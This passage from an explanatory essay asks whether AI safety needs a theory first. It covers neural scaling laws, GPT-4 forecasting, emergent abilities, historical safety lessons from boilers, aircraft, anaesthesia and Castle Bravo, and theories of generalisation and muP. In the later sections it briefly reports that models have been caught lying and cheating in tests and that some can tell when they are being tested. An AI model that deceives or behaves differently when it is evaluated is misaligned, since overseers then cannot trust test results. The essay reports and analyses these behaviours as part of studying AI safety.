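L is the final loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the measured losses. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because even someone who knew everything about English could not be sure of a writer's next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the exponent a sets how fast this loss shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, and b sets how fast it shrinks as the amount of text grows. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

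To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model named Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher but a quarter of the weights. For its 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

- size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of e^1.94, or about 7. The formula predicts a higher loss for Gopher, 1.99, because Gopher's smaller size term does not make up for its larger data term, 0.251. Consistent with this prediction, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks, including a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where it got 67.5% of the answers right, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

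### Correcting the constants

The formula's constants turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The formula fitted the recovered data badly. It also implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 and their other two methods supported 20. The precision Hoffmann and colleagues reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

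One cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that they had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, so their fitting program stopped before it had found the best values. Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, agrees with the advice to use about 20 tokens per weight.

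| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss with the 2022 constants | Loss with the 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla in both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The two sets of constants nearly agree about models that existed in 2022, but they diverge for larger ones. For a model trained with a hundred times Chinchilla's computation, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.81, slightly below the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate for a perfect predictor. Their estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Forecasters who extrapolate far beyond their measurements depend heavily on constants they know only roughly.

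Nobody can yet calculate the exponents in advance, so developers who want them for a new design have to train small versions and measure them. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theoretical results which suggest that both exponents might be about 0.5, but those results cover two-layer networks and idealised training methods, and the measured values are well below that. Ten times the data would divide the data term by 3.2 if b were 0.5, but divides it by only 1.9 if b is 0.28. Simon and colleagues group the scaling laws with Boyle's law for gases and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for almost seventy years before Newton derived them from gravity. Theorists have proposed several explanations of the scaling laws, but Simon and colleagues still list predicting them as an open problem.

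### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast made with a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Tuning such a large model by repeated trials was impractical, so OpenAI wanted to predict its performance from small models. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They extended the curve to the amount of computation planned for GPT-4 and very accurately predicted its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

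OpenAI's researchers also tried to predict GPT-4's programming skill. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model passes by writing a program that works. They averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems, and this number followed an approximate power law. Before training ended, they recorded forecasts for six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecasts were good for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

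The researchers had left out the 15 hardest problems. To extend a curve, they needed small models that solved a problem at least occasionally, because results in which every small model fails do not show when success will begin. The method therefore worked for skills that small models already had to some degree. It could not have predicted an ability that none of them had, which may be the most important kind to foresee for safety.

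GPT-4 also broke a trend on a test called Hindsight Neglect. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, so extrapolating would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but it did much better. Each question describes a gamble with its odds and outcome, and asks whether taking it was the right decision. In the worked examples that come first, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can learn the wrong rule and judge by the outcome.

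An accurate loss forecast also left much uncertain about what GPT-4 would be good at. The model scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but in the bottom 5% in competitive programming. It doubled GPT-3.5's score in one American school mathematics contest but scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5 in another from the same series.

### From loss to skills

Later research suggests that OpenAI's success with HumanEval was not typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, performance followed a simple curve on 18 of them (39%). On other tasks, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show any trend.

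Small changes in a test could alter the pattern. Performance on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure the loss mattered too. When Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of training data for teaching a model to answer questions about a passage, one looked better when they measured the loss on ordinary web pages, and the other looked better when they measured it on program code. Their evidence comes from only two earlier projects, and better methods may make skills easier to forecast. They compare the problem to training neural networks, which was once notoriously unreliable and became routine.

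Test scores are hard to forecast partly because of how tests turn probabilities into scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options. Suppose a small model assigns 10% to the right answer and 5% to the most likely wrong one, and a larger model assigns them 20% and 25%. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but its score on that question drops from one to zero because the wrong answer now has the higher probability. To forecast the score, a researcher has to forecast the probability of every option.

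Test scoring is also central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues answered that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make a steady improvement in single tokens look like a new ability. For example, if a ten-token answer earns a mark only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right less than 50% of the time, independently of the others, almost never succeeds. At 80% per token it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time, at 90% it does so 35% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time.

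Schaeffer's explanation covers many cases but not all. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen measures make the irregular results less common but do not eliminate them. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with a smoother measure. A smooth measure is also useful to a forecaster only if someone can convert it into the result that matters. A program with one wrong token in twenty will usually not run, so its user cares about the all-or-nothing score. Schaeffer and colleagues did show that an apparent jump does not prove that anything sudden happened inside the model.

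*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Models pre-trained on the same data have about equal capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size and architecture. A developer who trains a series of models on one dataset can therefore use loss as a rough guide to their capabilities, but this doesn't work for comparing two companies' models that were trained on different data.

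### Why the loss says little about conduct

A model's conduct is harder to forecast than its skill because the loss is an average over every token, and the tokens that reveal dangerous conduct may be very rare. Suppose one token in a million determines whether a program sends its user's password to a stranger. If a model gave the safe token a probability of one in a thousand instead of near certainty, its loss would rise by only 0.000007, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

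Accurately predicting bad behaviour also lowers the loss as much as accurately predicting good behaviour. A model with a lower loss is better at continuing an honest person's letter, and usually a swindler's too. Whether it acts like the honest person or the swindler when a user asks for help depends largely on post-training, and small amounts of post-training have changed models' behaviour in ways that nobody had forecast.

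### Scaling in late 2026

Developers still use scaling laws to plan pre-training, but pre-training now accounts for less of their progress than it did in 2022. They also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and have the models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. When OpenAI introduced its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, it showed that scores on a mathematics contest rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used, both in reinforcement learning and in reasoning when answering. A developer can therefore improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, an effect that the formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann don't include.

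Performance in reinforcement learning also follows predictable curves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for experiments. They found that the share of test problems a model solved followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at a ceiling. They could predict the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run well from the first half. Different training recipes had different ceilings, and a recipe that led early in training did not always have the highest one. These curves improve on loss forecasts because they predict scores directly, but they do so only for problems similar to those in training.

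Capabilities have risen faster than most people expected from the slow fall in loss. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish between the best models. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had not.

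Scaling laws for pre-training loss could not have predicted when that rise would happen, because nobody knew how to convert a loss into a score on research mathematics. But the laws did justify the spending that made the rise possible. In 2020, a company could not have known what a model trained with a thousand times the computation would be able to do, but it had good reason to expect a lower loss, and lower losses had usually brought new skills.

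This is strong evidence against the necessity claim. Developers had no theory of intelligence, but they could measure a few small models and predict an important property of one trained with ten thousand times as much computation. Defenders of the claim had expected people without such a theory to be guessing. Someone can still argue that present systems lack some human ability that only a theory will supply. To make that argument testable, they would have to name an ability that does not improve as developers add computation, data and reinforcement learning. Several abilities that people once named, such as common sense and mathematical reasoning, have improved.

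The success of scaling laws at forecasting loss does not weaken the case for theory-first alignment. Developers can forecast loss because they can measure it accurately in models of any size. To forecast alignment in the same way, they would need a measure of a model's goals, and good test results do not provide one.

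## Steam engines, aircraft, anaesthetics and the hydrogen bomb

In December 2017 the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi told a conference that the field had become "alchemy", because it relied on methods that nobody could explain. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers had almost always built things before anyone understood them. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, he wrote, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. This is a good argument against the claim that building a capable system requires a theory of how it works. But steam engines and aeroplanes also killed many people, so the history matters for safety too, where the question is whether a theory stopped the deaths.

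LeCun's list is uneven. Radio did precede information theory, as he says, but it grew out of James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism from the 1860s. VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reports a related objection from a critic, Gilbert, that the engineers behind such inventions built on natural science, while deep learning grew from a metaphor about neurons. Steam engines and aircraft did build partly on natural science, but anaesthesia hardly did.

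### Steam: a theory of efficiency and a problem with boilers

Thomas Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of a coal mine near Dudley in 1712. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Newcomen could draw on seventeenth-century experiments with air pressure, but nobody had a theory of how heat produces motion. James Watt saw that reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the steam. He patented a separate condenser in 1769, and his engines burned less than half as much coal.

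More than a century after Newcomen, the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824) that people were still trying to improve steam engines "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. He argued that an engine works by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one, and that an ideal engine could also run backwards, using work to return the heat. If another engine got more work from the same heat, part of that work could drive the ideal engine backwards and return the heat to the furnace. The pair would have work left over and could run forever without fuel. Since that is impossible, no engine can get more work from the same heat than the ideal one, whether it uses steam, alcohol vapour or air.

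Carnot wrongly believed that heat was a substance that engines never used up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired his argument around 1850. In the modern version, an engine can convert at most a fraction 1 − C/H of the heat it takes in to work, where H and C are the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies, measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 150 °C (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 313/423, or 26%.

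Nobody can use this theory to predict when a boiler will burst, because that depends on the iron, the rivets, the rust and the water level. Carnot thought that people had "greatly exaggerated" the danger of steamships. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Most steamboat boilers exploded at or near a dock. The pump that fed them ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept boiling the water away. Once the level fell too far, the fire weakened the exposed metal. Boatmen knew from experience that explosions went with low water, but they did not know why.

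Many of them believed false explanations. One was that water inside the boiler broke up into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that fresh water flashed into high-pressure steam when it entered an overheated boiler. After an explosion in 1830 killed about 60 people near Memphis, the US government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and refuted both theories. They found that injecting water lowered the pressure, and that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But apart from instalments in its own journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and few people on the rivers read it.

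Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838. The law required inspections twice a year but did not say what to check, and the inspectors' only income was a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boat. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on explosions. A second law, in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also set a maximum pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case, and let inspectors license engineers. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0095 projected from the earlier trend.

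The second law probably reduced explosions, but it was not the only cause of the decline. Explosions per person-mile had already fallen by more than 90% between 1825 and 1851, as mechanics improved the iron and gauges and introduced a pump that kept running at the dock. Some of these improvements spread just before the law, so the projection cannot fully separate their effects from those of inspection.

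Thermodynamics did not end the explosions either. In 1865 three boilers on the steamship Sultana blew up and more than 1,500 people died. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) printed an insurer's count of 170 American explosions in 1880, with 259 deaths. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the number of explosions in the 1880s above 2,000. Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) recounts that a witness told Parliament in 1870 that factory boilers had no inspection whatever. A British law of 1882 required owners to report an explosion within 24 hours and state which part had failed. In the United States, a shoe factory boiler killed 58 people at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905. ASME published its first code for building boilers in 1914, over the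 protests of some manufacturers and railway managers. By then engineers had known for decades how to make boilers much safer, and the remaining problem was getting owners to do it.

### Flight: measurements first, and a test that misled

Wilbur and Orville Wright had a formula for lift before they had an aeroplane:

lift = k × area × speed² × C.

Here k is a constant for air pressure, and C depends on the shape and angle of the wing. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They suspected the published numbers, so they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan and tested well over a hundred model wings. They concluded that k was about 0.0033. The customary value of 0.005 would by itself make the predicted lift about 50% too high. Their 1902 glider flew well, and they flew a powered machine in December 1903.

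Mathematicians explained lift at about the same time. Martin Kutta published a calculation for a curved wing in 1902, and Nikolai Zhukovsky gave a general formula in 1906, but the Wrights used neither. Ludwig Prandtl's theory of 1918 let designers calculate the lift and drag of a whole wing. So Yudkowsky was right that people who want to fly need the concept of lift, but the Wrights needed only to measure it, without deriving it from theory.

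Early flying was very dangerous for the few people who tried it. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and in 1908 Thomas Selfridge became the first passenger to die in a powered aeroplane crash, when a propeller on Orville Wright's machine broke. By the time large numbers of passengers flew, designers could learn from decades of such accidents as well as from Prandtl's theory.

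Theory and experience still did not prevent the failure of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with every cause they could think of. Flights resumed in March, and sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

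Investigators at Farnborough then put a Comet in a tank of water and pumped its cabin up and down to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin tore open at the corner of an opening. The cause was metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, which August Wöhler had studied in railway axles a century earlier. De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it had survived more than 15,000 cycles. But engineers had previously pumped that section up to twice its working pressure, which stretched the metal at the weak points and made it more resistant to cracking than that in passenger aircraft. Engineers made later airliners safer by testing whole airframes for fatigue and designing them to survive a single crack.

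### Anaesthesia: safe dosing without a settled mechanism

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon removed a tumour from his neck. Surgeons in many countries adopted ether within months, and chloroform followed in 1847. Nobody knew how either drug made patients unconscious, and researchers still disagree about much of how they do so.

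In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy fifteen-year-old, died under chloroform while a doctor removed her toenail. Similar deaths continued for decades. The London physician John Snow measured how much vapour patients breathed, built inhalers to control it, and argued that strong doses of chloroform could stop the heart. But two commissions in Hyderabad in the late 1880s concluded from animal experiments that breathing always failed before the heart, and advised doctors to watch the breathing and ignore the pulse. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed that light chloroform anaesthesia could cause a fatal heart rhythm. Like the hydrogen theory of boilers, the commissions' confident but wrong explanation was more dangerous than admitting ignorance, because doctors who followed their advice would not check the pulse.

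Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This rule still holds for most inhaled anaesthetics. Halothane, for example, dissolves in oil about 160 times as well as nitrous oxide and works at roughly one 140th of the concentration. The rule suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also affect a protein with no fat around it, in proportion to their strength, so action on proteins could explain the rule too. Most researchers now think that proteins in nerve cells are the main targets, but they have not settled how the effects on these proteins produce unconsciousness.

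Doctors did not need to settle how anaesthetics work to give the right dose. Since the 1960s they have measured the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin, and adjusted the dose from there. Instruments now track the oxygen in the blood and the carbon dioxide in the breath, so a doctor can notice a disconnected tube before it harms the patient. Henry Beecher and Donald Todd found that anaesthesia caused or contributed to one death per 1,560 patients in ten American hospitals between 1948 and 1952. Guohua Li and colleagues later estimated about one death per 120,000 surgical hospital stays for 1999 to 2005. The two studies counted deaths differently, but few people doubt that the fall was large. Drugs and training also improved between the two studies.

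### Castle Bravo: theory first, and a wrong forecast

With nuclear weapons, the theory came first. Physicists worked out from theory and laboratory measurements that an atomic bomb was possible before anyone had built one, and they designed the hydrogen bomb using extensive calculations. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15, more than double the prediction.

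Fallout from the test spread over 7,000 square miles. *Castle Bravo* (2013), a US government history, estimates that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The military evacuated three atolls, and the fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which protected people from fallout without improving anyone's forecasts.

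Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject as false the usual explanation that the designers left out a reaction. According to popular histories and the laboratory's own documents, the designers treated lithium-7, one of two kinds of lithium in the fuel, as inert, when it in fact produces tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. Los Alamos scientists did badly underestimate the reaction, and their figure for it rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos simulated the test with modern computer codes, the results showed that lithium-7 had added little to the explosion. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes.

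Bates and Chadwick suspect errors elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say that nobody may ever fully know the reason. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the detailed calculations are in an internal report. If Bates and Chadwick are right, the designers had a good theory of nuclear reactions but still could not forecast the yield of a new design, and later scientists accepted too simple an explanation for decades.

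### Intellectual debt

In 2019 the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain gave the name "intellectual debt" to the drawbacks of using answers before anyone can explain them. The name is an analogy with "technical debt", the programmers' term for hasty changes that make a system harder to maintain. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) takes its main examples from medicine. According to its label, the wakefulness drug modafinil works by an unknown mechanism. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, but John Vane had already found in 1971 that its main effect is to block the production of substances involved in pain.

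Zittrain thinks such debts are often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He sees three dangers. Without an explanation, people cannot easily predict what will happen in unusual situations, including ones an attacker creates. MIT researchers, for example, made a plastic turtle that looked normal to people but that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle from every angle. Debts can also compound when systems interact. And if companies are satisfied with answers alone, fewer scientists may look for explanations.

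His example of compounding involves no machine learning. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to set the price of a biology book. One always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other always charged 1.27059 times the first one's. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. At one round a day, prices double roughly every three days, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million.

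Either seller could have fully explained their own rule, so understanding every part of a system is not enough to predict the whole. Not understanding the parts makes prediction harder, because nobody can work out the combined effect of rules they cannot write down. Testing can't easily make up for this, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and the number of larger combinations grows much faster. Zittrain writes that doctors discover many interactions only after a drug is on sale.

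He proposes a "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can investigate the most dangerous ones first. This might require companies whose systems are widely used to deposit their data and algorithms where academics could study them. The proposal resembles Britain's 1882 boiler law, which helped investigators by making owners report what had failed, but the balance sheet would record dependence before an accident.

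### Is this lack of understanding unprecedented?

Amodei writes that people's ignorance of how their own AI systems work is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Cheng (2026) disagrees in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that people usually use things before they understand them, and that they farmed for ten thousand years before molecular biology.

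Amodei's claim is too strong as a general claim about technology. Surgeons have relied on anaesthetics for 180 years without an agreed explanation of how they work, and breeders who knew nothing about genes or nerve cells produced dogs that can herd sheep. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people understand many systems, such as economies and developing brains, in principle but not in detail.

A narrower version of the claim is more convincing, namely that no earlier technology combined such a wide range of uses with so little knowledge of its inner workings. Newcomen, Watt and the Wrights lacked a full first-principles theory, but they had mechanistic explanations and could say what every part of their machines was for. The makers of a language model can list every operation it performs but cannot say what most of its parts do, which is very unusual for a machine. Anaesthetics and sheepdogs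 are closer to language models in this respect, but an anaesthetic does one job, and people had lived with dogs for thousands of years before they depended on them for much.

### When safety did not have to wait for theory

People made boilers, aircraft and anaesthetics much safer without a complete theory because several conditions held, at least roughly. They could repeat trials, see failures, and rely on the technology to behave much the same from day to day. The technology also changed slowly enough for them to learn, and each accident did limited damage. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

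AI's greatest advantage here is how easily developers can repeat trials. Farnborough's engineers had to destroy an aircraft to learn how long it would last, whereas a developer can run the same model a million times, return it exactly to an earlier state and record every number inside it. But the trials have to resemble real use, and the Comet's first fatigue test shows that thousands of successful repetitions can mislead engineers.

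Some failures are much harder to notice than others. A burst boiler was obvious, even if people disagreed about the cause. The harm from asbestos was harder to notice because it causes disease decades after people breathe it in. With AI, users soon notice a program that crashes, but they may not notice slightly slanted advice or a hidden weakness in code. Amodei compares talking to a model to find out whether it is deceitful to asking people whether they are terrorists, which is not useless but is clearly unreliable. Developers have nevertheless caught models lying and cheating in tests, so people disagree about how much remains hidden.

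Researchers also dispute whether AI behaves stably enough for past results to be a guide. The weights of a finished model do not deteriorate with age, but companies replace their models often and connect them to new tools. Ether works the same way whether or not it is being tested, but some language models can detect that they are in a test, and researchers disagree about how much this changes their behaviour.

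AI does not meet the condition of slow change. The typical pressure in American boilers rose from about 30 to 80 pounds per square inch between 1850 and 1890, according to ASME, and even at that pace boiler rules came late. The hardest tier of FrontierMath went from launch to saturation in fourteen months. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful AI would arrive sooner. People can choose the pace of AI, though, unlike the properties of iron or ether. Amodei suggested using export controls on chips to gain a year or two, and democracies could spend part of that time understanding their models before building stronger ones.

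AI accidents have so far done little enough damage that developers could learn from them. A flaw in a widely used model reaches all its users at once. But the developer can withdraw the model, as the airline withdrew the Comet, unless people have already downloaded the weights. The disagreement is about whether a future system could do so much harm that there would be no second try.

The Manhattan Project faced a question of this kind in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody could settle that by trial and error. Hans Bethe and others calculated that burning air would lose heat faster than it produced it, so the fire would go out. They needed only a limit on one kind of outcome, with a margin large enough to cover their errors, and they could find it without a complete theory of the bomb. Even later, weapon designers could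 not always predict the size of an explosion, as Castle Bravo showed.

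## The search for a theory of deep learning

Like Bethe's calculation, statistical learning theory sets a limit on how badly things can go. The theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970, limits how much worse a program can do on new examples than on the examples it was trained on. For large neural networks this limit is too loose to be useful, and theorists of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, are still looking for a replacement.

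### A limit on bad luck

Suppose a program has to choose one of M rules for telling cats from dogs, and it has m labelled pictures to choose with. A rule's error rate on those pictures resembles the result of an opinion poll, because it estimates the rate for all pictures from a sample. For a single rule fixed in advance, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than g is at most 2e^(−2mg²). But the program picks whichever rule did best, and if there are many rules, one of them may have done well by luck, just as one of a thousand students who guess every answer may pass an exam. The chance that at least one of the M estimates is that far out is at most M times as large. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for g gives

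g = √(ln(40M) / 2m).

With a million rules and 50,000 pictures, g is 0.013. The programmer can be 95% confident that the chosen rule will do at most 1.3 percentage points worse on new pictures than on the old ones, as long as both come from the same source.

Each possible combination of weights in a neural network counts as a rule. A small image network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has about 2 to the power of 53 million combinations, and the formula gives g = 19. This means the network will do at most 1,900 percentage points worse on new pictures, which is uninformative because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points.

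Theorists have better measures of complexity than the number of weights. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that the classical theory relies on the capacity of a class of rules, which is roughly how flexibly the rules can fit arbitrary labels. Capacity need not follow the number of weights. The family of curves sin(ax) has one adjustable number, a, but infinite capacity. The theory supported the advice, which statisticians followed for decades, to keep the class of rules simple or else accept a worse fit in exchange for simplicity.

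### Networks that memorise noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether low capacity could explain the success of image networks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. They used the true labels first and then random ones, so a frog might be labeled "truck". A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them.

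| Network | Labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, a convolutional network (1.65 million weights) | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network (1.74 million weights) | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised the random labels perfectly, with the same training settings and only somewhat more time. They did this even when the pictures were random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

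Some bounds on the gap between a network's accuracy on training pictures and on new ones depend only on what the network could fit. Such a bound has the same value for true and random labels, because the network and the number of pictures are the same. With random labels, Inception's gap is 90 points, so the bound must be at least 90 points. It therefore cannot explain why the gap is only 14 points with true labels.

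Zhang and colleagues also examined the usual methods for discouraging memorisation, such as penalising large weights and cropping the pictures at random. Using both raised Inception's accuracy on new pictures from about 86% to 89%, so the methods help, but most of its success does not depend on them.

None of this refutes the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorems guarantee good results for every possible source of data, including one whose labels are random. A network can do well on real photographs without such a guarantee.

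### Double descent

Statisticians also expected a model's error on new examples to fall at first as the model gained weights, then rise once it began to fit chance patterns in the data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a different pattern, called double descent. When they enlarged several kinds of model past the point where the models fitted the training data perfectly, the error rose as expected until about that point, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

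A likely reason is that a model with barely enough weights to fit the data can do so in very few ways, while a larger one can do so in many, and gradient descent is more likely to reach some of these than others. For example, the network y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can fit a single training example in which both inputs are 1 and y is 2 with weights such as (1, 1), (2, 0) or (6, −4). If both weights start at zero, the slopes of the error with respect to each are always equal, so training changes them equally and ends at (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit.

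Many theorists call this a preference for simplicity and invoke Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that nobody has proved that this kind of simplicity leads to good predictions. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of rules, but the new explanation relies on the simplicity of a single rule, which depends on how people describe it. In the example, measuring x₂ in centimetres instead of metres would make the trained network rely almost entirely on x₂. The explanation works only if the preference suits the data, and theorists still need to explain why it does.

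### A theory that engineers could use

Theory has been more useful for choosing the learning rate, or step size. If the rate is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, the loss explodes. The best rate usually falls as a network gets wider, with more neurons in each layer. A rate that suits a small model can therefore be too high for a large one, and trying many rates on the largest models is too expensive.

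*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu et al., 2022) explains the shift using a network with one input, n neurons and one output. Neuron i multiplies the input by a weight uᵢ. The output layer multiplies each neuron's result by a weight vᵢ and adds up the results, so the output is the input times the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. Normally each u starts as a random number of size about 1 and each v as a random number of size about 1/√n. The products are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel, and the output starts at about the same size whatever the width.

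One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θuᵢ to each vᵢ and θvᵢ to each uᵢ, where θ is a number that depends on the example and the loss. The change in the v's adds θ times the sum of the uᵢ² to the output. The squares cannot cancel because none of them is negative, and their sum is about n, the width of the network. The same step therefore changes the output about a hundred times as much in a network a hundred times as wide.

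Dividing the learning rate by n prevents the explosion, but then the u's of a wide network hardly change. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, starts the v's at a size of about 1/n, divides their learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate of the u's by n.

| Method | Effect of changing the v's | Effect of changing the u's |
|---|---|---|
| Usual start, learning rate 1 | nθ | θ |
| Usual start, learning rate 1/n | θ | θ/n |
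| μP | θ | θ |

With μP, neither effect depends on the width, so engineers can find a good learning rate on a narrow network and copy it to a wide one. Across image networks 256 to 8,192 neurons wide, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold under the usual method but stayed the same under μP.

Yang and colleagues then tuned a language model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The whole search used 7% of the computation needed to train the large model once. The resulting model beat the original GPT-3 of that size and was comparable to one twice as large. Some of the gain may have come from the new model's more precise arithmetic and different handling of word positions.

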